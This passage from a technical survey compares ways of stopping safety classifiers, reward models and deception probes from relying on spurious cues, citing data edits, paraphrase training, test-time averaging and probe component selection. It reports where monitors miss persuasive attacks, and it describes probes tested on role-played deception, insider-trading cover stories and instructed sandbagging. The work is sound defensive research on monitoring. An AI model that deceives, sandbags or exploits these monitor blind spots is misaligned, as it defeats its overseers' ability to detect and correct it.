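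Karne then fine-tuned Qwen3Guard, a text classifier, on different mixtures of data. Each version used a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary conversations. The figures below are percentages, and the first column of results covers only indirect requests that Gemma answers:

| Training data | Harmful requests caught | False alarms, indirect harmless requests | False alarms, harmless requests with alarming words | Attacks caught, 24 other test sets |
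|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 23.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 44.2 |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42.2 | 0.2 | 13.7 | 46.1 |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 97.8 | 16.1 | 11.2 | 64.0 |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 88.9 | 1.1 | 9.4 | 55.3 |
| The same, plus safe prompts that resemble harmful ones | 91.4 | 2.1 | 8.3 | 44.1 |

When only the harmful training requests appeared in three wordings, the classifier caught almost all harmful requests but treated indirect phrasing as a sign of harm. Rewriting the harmless requests in the same way removed most of the false alarms this caused. The drop from 64.0% to 55.3% on the other test sets is hard to judge because those sets contain only harmful prompts, so a classifier can score well on them by flagging all indirect phrasing.

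The last row shows how extra data can introduce a new cue. The added safe prompts were mostly indirect and close to harmful topics, as persuasive attacks are. With these prompts added, the share of persuasive attacks caught fell from 36.1% to 3.5%. A developer who balances one cue therefore has to check which other styles now appear under only one label.

Alarming words were one such style. Karne added harmless requests containing these words to the training data, in all three wordings, and added a term to the loss to keep the scores of harmless text close to the original classifier's. False alarms on harmless requests with alarming words fell from 9.4% to 4.8%, but the share of persuasive attacks caught also fell, from 36.1% to 23.4%.

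### Edited pairs

To make an edited pair for training a classifier, the developer can change the cause and the label together, or change the spurious cue and keep the label.

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, added copies of training reviews with the causal words replaced by antonyms and the labels flipped. In their book review data, "free" was common in negative reviews such as "This was a free book that sounded boring to me". Their program replaced "boring" with "interesting" and labelled the new review positive. If "free" appears in 80 negative and 20 positive reviews, adding an edited copy of each review gives 100 of each, so the word no longer predicts the label, and the developer doesn't have to know that it was a cue.

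The program has to find the causal words, though. It looks for two nearly identical sentences with opposite labels and checks which word differs. Fifty causal words supplied by people gave about the same accuracy as 1,700 reviews rewritten by hand.

For safety classifiers, the causal feature is often intent. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes training pairs that share a topic and surface form but differ in intent, so that a term such as "chlorine gas" appears under both labels. *SafetyPairs* (2025) applies the idea to images. Adding edited, safe versions of unsafe images helped linear probes most when there were few training examples.

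Srivastava and colleagues combine both kinds of pair in Crome, a method for training reward models. It has four steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the attributes that should determine an answer's quality, such as factuality.
2. It rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse. The better version becomes the preferred answer.
3. The method attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties, since neither answer is relevant any more.
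4. A filter keeps the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, a preference pair has the usual loss $-\ln\sigma(\Delta)$, while a tie has the loss

$$-\tfrac12\big[\ln\sigma(\Delta) + \ln\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

which is smallest when both answers get the same score. A longer answer thus earns no credit for length when it answers the wrong question. The tie loss is itself a causal penalty, but one that works on edited examples instead of comparing environments.

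Accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench, in per cent, for reward models built on Gemma 2 9B that score each answer separately:

| Training | Average | Safety | Difficult chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.1 | 69.3 | 58.9 |
| RRM, an earlier method that also adds data | 83.5 | 73.1 | 69.2 |
| Crome | 85.5 | 84.1 | 65.8 |

Crome improved safety most, but RRM did better on difficult chat. The result does not depend entirely on a strong editing model. With the open model Gemma 3 27B as editor and reward models that compare two answers directly, Crome averaged 67.9% accuracy on prompts and answers altered without changing their meaning, compared with 64.7% for RRM and 60.0% for ordinary training. Removing the ties made Crome less accurate.

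The ties would need care in a safety monitor. A poison recipe is still dangerous when it follows a question about gardening, so it would be wrong to label it as equal to a harmless answer.

### Paraphrases without labels

A developer who cannot name the cue can still ask for the same verdict on every phrasing of an answer. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, did this for six text classifiers from three families. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, paraphrased answers and then discarded paraphrases that it judged to have a different meaning. The researchers trained each classifier to bring its safety scores $p_1,\dots,p_n$ for a set of paraphrases towards a common target $\hat p$:

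$$\mathcal L = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}|p_i-\hat p| .$$

The choice of target matters because a classifier can become perfectly consistent by calling everything safe. Using the average score as the target lowered accuracy on a separate benchmark by 0.7% for the larger classifiers and 1.3% for the smaller ones. Pinneri and Louizos instead use the 25th percentile of the scores when a few paraphrases look unusually safe, the 75th when a few look unusually unsafe, and the 40th otherwise. This target raised accuracy for five of the six classifiers and left it almost unchanged for the sixth.

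An answer flips if at least one of its paraphrases gets a different verdict from the original. The average flip rate fell from 44.5% to 24.7% for Llama Guard 3 8B and from 27.9% to 9.1% for Granite Guardian 8B. These averages give equal weight to three groups of answers, those the classifier first rated unsafe, ambiguous and safe. The flip rate among confidently safe answers was already below 1%.

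Results on unfamiliar styles, such as legal language and pirate talk, were mixed. The flip rate among answers that Llama Guard 3 8B classified as unsafe fell from 58.3% to 37.0%, but the rate among answers it confidently classified as safe rose from 6.5% to 10.0%. For Granite Guardian 8B, the rate among confidently safe answers rose from 18.9% to 26.9%.

The check on meaning is also weak. On a standard set of sentence pairs, people judged only 64% of the pairs that Qwen accepted to be close in meaning. A stricter confidence threshold raised this to 92%, but missed over 90% of the suitable pairs. When an edit changes the meaning, consistent scores are the wrong goal. In one example, "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access". The original Llama Guard gave the second sentence a safety score of 0.90, while the retrained one gave it 0.44, which counts as unsafe.

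### Averaging over edits at test time

Developers who cannot retrain a monitor can edit its input instead. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, create one version of each text for every value of a known cue, run the classifier on each version and average the predictions:

$$f(x) = \sum_s w_s\, M(\tau(x,s)) .$$

Here $\tau(x,s)$ is the text with the cue set to $s$, $M$ is the classifier's predicted probability, and the weights $w_s$ add up to 1. If the edits change only the cue, the average no longer depends on the cue's original value.

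Equal weights preserve the ranking that the best cue-free classifier would give, but not its probabilities. Suppose a cue appears in 95% of one class and 5% of the other, so that it shifts the log odds by 2.94 in either direction. A case that the cue-free classifier would put at 80% gets 98.7% in one version and 17.4% in the other, for an average of 58%. A monitor that averages would therefore need a new threshold.

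Matton and colleagues tested this on six language models. One task was to grade solutions to maths problems, where the cue was a sentence giving the user's opinion. The other was to tell attorneys from paralegals, with gender as the cue. In both tasks they reversed the cue after training at the 95% level. The table gives the average AUROC:

| Task | What the models learned to predict | Without averaging | Equal-weight averaging | Training on balanced data |
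|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Text and label | 0.062 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
| Maths | Label only | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| Occupation | Text and label | 0.271 | 0.913 | 0.938 |
| Occupation | Label only | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 |

Averaging came close to balanced training in three of the four cases. It also raised the AUROC of models that had not been fine-tuned, from 0.113 to 0.609 on maths and from 0.762 to 0.792 on occupations. Weighting each version by the probability the model assigned to its text sometimes gave more accurate probabilities, but it lowered AUROC on occupations from 0.945 to 0.814 when the models had learned only the label.

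The method needs one classifier run per cue value, plus the edit. A simple rule can change an opinion, but Matton and colleagues used Claude Opus to change gender in the biographies. A probe's main advantage is that it takes little compute, and sending every conversation to a large editing model would cancel that. For a deception probe, the developer would also have to recompute the activations on an edited prompt, with an answer that the model might not have given to that prompt.

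### Choosing directions before training a probe

Feature selection removes inputs before the probe can learn to use them. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) selects among principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. It uses a language model's description of each component instead of labels for the cue.

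The probes were trained on layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 231 role-play answers, 172 of them deceptive. The three tests used other situations. In two, the model played a trader who had used inside information, and it either reported on the trade or answered a direct question about it. In the third, called sandbagging, the model followed an instruction to underperform on some tasks.

The selection worked as follows:

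1. Compute the first 100 principal components of the training activations.
2. For each component, show GPT-5-mini the eight training examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest.
3. Ask it to describe the contrast and rate from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere.
4. Repeat the rating and keep the components that get the highest observed score, 6, both times.
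5. Train an ordinary logistic probe on the 19 components that remain.

| Probe | Trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with labelled test-domain data | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on test-domain data, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The direct question about the trade is less informative, because the ordinary probe already had an AUROC of 0.874 and most selections did about as well.

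The third row is an upper bound. A developer could not use its method on an unknown shift because it needs labelled examples from the new situation. Yoo and Skapars added components one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved the score on those examples, and then tested the probe on other examples from the same situation. The probe's weights still came from the role-play data. Selection from descriptions closed 78% of the gap to this upper bound on the trading report but only 25% on sandbagging.

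The 19 components with the most variance did worse on both tests, so having fewer inputs does not explain the improvement. Keeping the components with the largest weights in the role-play probe transferred only about as well as using all activations. The descriptions seem to contain information that the training labels do not. One of the components with the top score contrasted denial and deflection with giving details.

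Some useful directions also received low ratings. A component that contrasted medical leave with project updates was rated only 3, although the search with labelled data had chosen it for both the trading report and sandbagging. All the results come from one model and one training set. Like the matched probes of Natarajan and colleagues, the method depends on a good guess about the kind of deception to expect.

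A developer can also suppress a cue inside a trained classifier. *When Refusal Looks Safe* reports that suppressing selected internal components reduced the errors caused by refusal phrases and had little effect on how well the classifier recognised real refusals.

### Reweighting and generative classifiers

Reweighting gives a similar result to randomising a cue without creating new text. Each example gets the weight

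$$w = \frac{P(y)\,P(c)}{P(y,c)},$$

so rare combinations of label and cue count for more. In the table of 1,000 requests, the common combinations get a weight of 0.625 and the rare ones 2.5, and each combination then counts as 250 examples.

Weighting makes the estimate noisier. By the usual formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, the 1,000 weighted requests give about as much precision as 640 equally weighted ones. If the cue matched the label 99% of the time, the effective sample size would be only about 40. If it always matched, two of the combinations of cue and label would be missing, and no weights could make up for them.

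Feder and colleagues compared reweighting with edited data on restaurant reviews in which mentioning food correlated with the rating. When that correlation changed, accuracy was 64% with ordinary training, 68% with reweighting and 75% with edits based on matched reviews. Adding unmatched reviews from a language model lowered accuracy to 62%.

A generative classifier needs no label for the cue. Instead of predicting the label from the text, it learns how probable the text is under each label and applies Bayes' rule:

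$$P(y\mid x) \propto P(x\mid y)\,P(y).$$

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained a small language model on texts that each began with a marker for the label. To classify a new text, they ran the model once with each marker and chose the label whose marker made the text more probable.

An ordinary classifier can stop learning once a cue explains most labels, while a generative classifier has to keep modelling the rest of the text. With unlimited data and a perfect model, however, applying Bayes' rule to the generative model gives the same prediction as the ideal ordinary classifier, including its use of the cue. Any advantage must come from how the two learn from limited data.

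On a test of toxic comments, the generative classifier raised accuracy in the worst group from 53.3% to 61.4%, but overall accuracy fell from 90.6% to 79.8%. It also did better in the worst group or new environment on four image benchmarks. In a simulation by Li and colleagues, its advantage over logistic regression disappeared when the reliable feature became noisy. The reliable features for detecting subtle deception may well be noisy too.

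### Comparison with a penalty

| Method | What the developer must know | Main cost | Shifts it can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised or edited data | The cue, or the causes of the label | Writing and checking edits | Changes in how an edited cue relates to the label |
| Paraphrase training | When two texts mean the same | Paraphrases and fine-tuning | Changes in wording like those in the paraphrases |
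| Test-time averaging | The cue and its possible values | An edit and several runs per input | Changes in how the cue relates to the label |
| Component selection | What deception looks like in general | Descriptions of about 100 components | Loss of cues that occupy separate components |
| Reweighting | The cue's value in every example | A larger sample | Changes in how the cue relates to the label |
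| Generative classifier | No cue | A language model run per label | Loss of cues less consistent than the real signal |
| IRM | The environment of every example | Environments that expose the cue | Changes in cues that varied in training |

Feder and colleagues made the direct comparison. They trained classifiers to find medical conditions in hospital notes and tested them on notes from other hospitals. The spurious cue was the writing style of the doctor or nurse, which they edited in the notes' vectors instead of their words. They took the vector of a patient's earlier note and added the change between the earlier and final notes of a similar patient whose final note had a different author.

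Training on edited data improved precision by more than 7 points and recall by more than 8 compared with ordinary training. IRM, a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) penalty, reweighting and training for the worst-performing group also helped, but clearly less. The comparison was not quite equal, because the edits also used medications and laboratory results to find similar patients. In a separate simulation, even edits that changed the cue by only about a fifth of the intended amount beat the alternatives when the cue was strong.

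None of the experiments on Crome, paraphrase training, test-time averaging, component selection or generative classifiers included IRM or an MMD penalty, and neither did Karne's. Results from separate studies are a poor substitute for a direct comparison because their setups differ. For example, IRM and test-time averaging have both been tested on telling attorneys from paralegals with gender reversed, but the IRM test used a small frozen model and some deliberately wrong training labels, while Matton and colleagues fine-tuned much larger models on correct labels.
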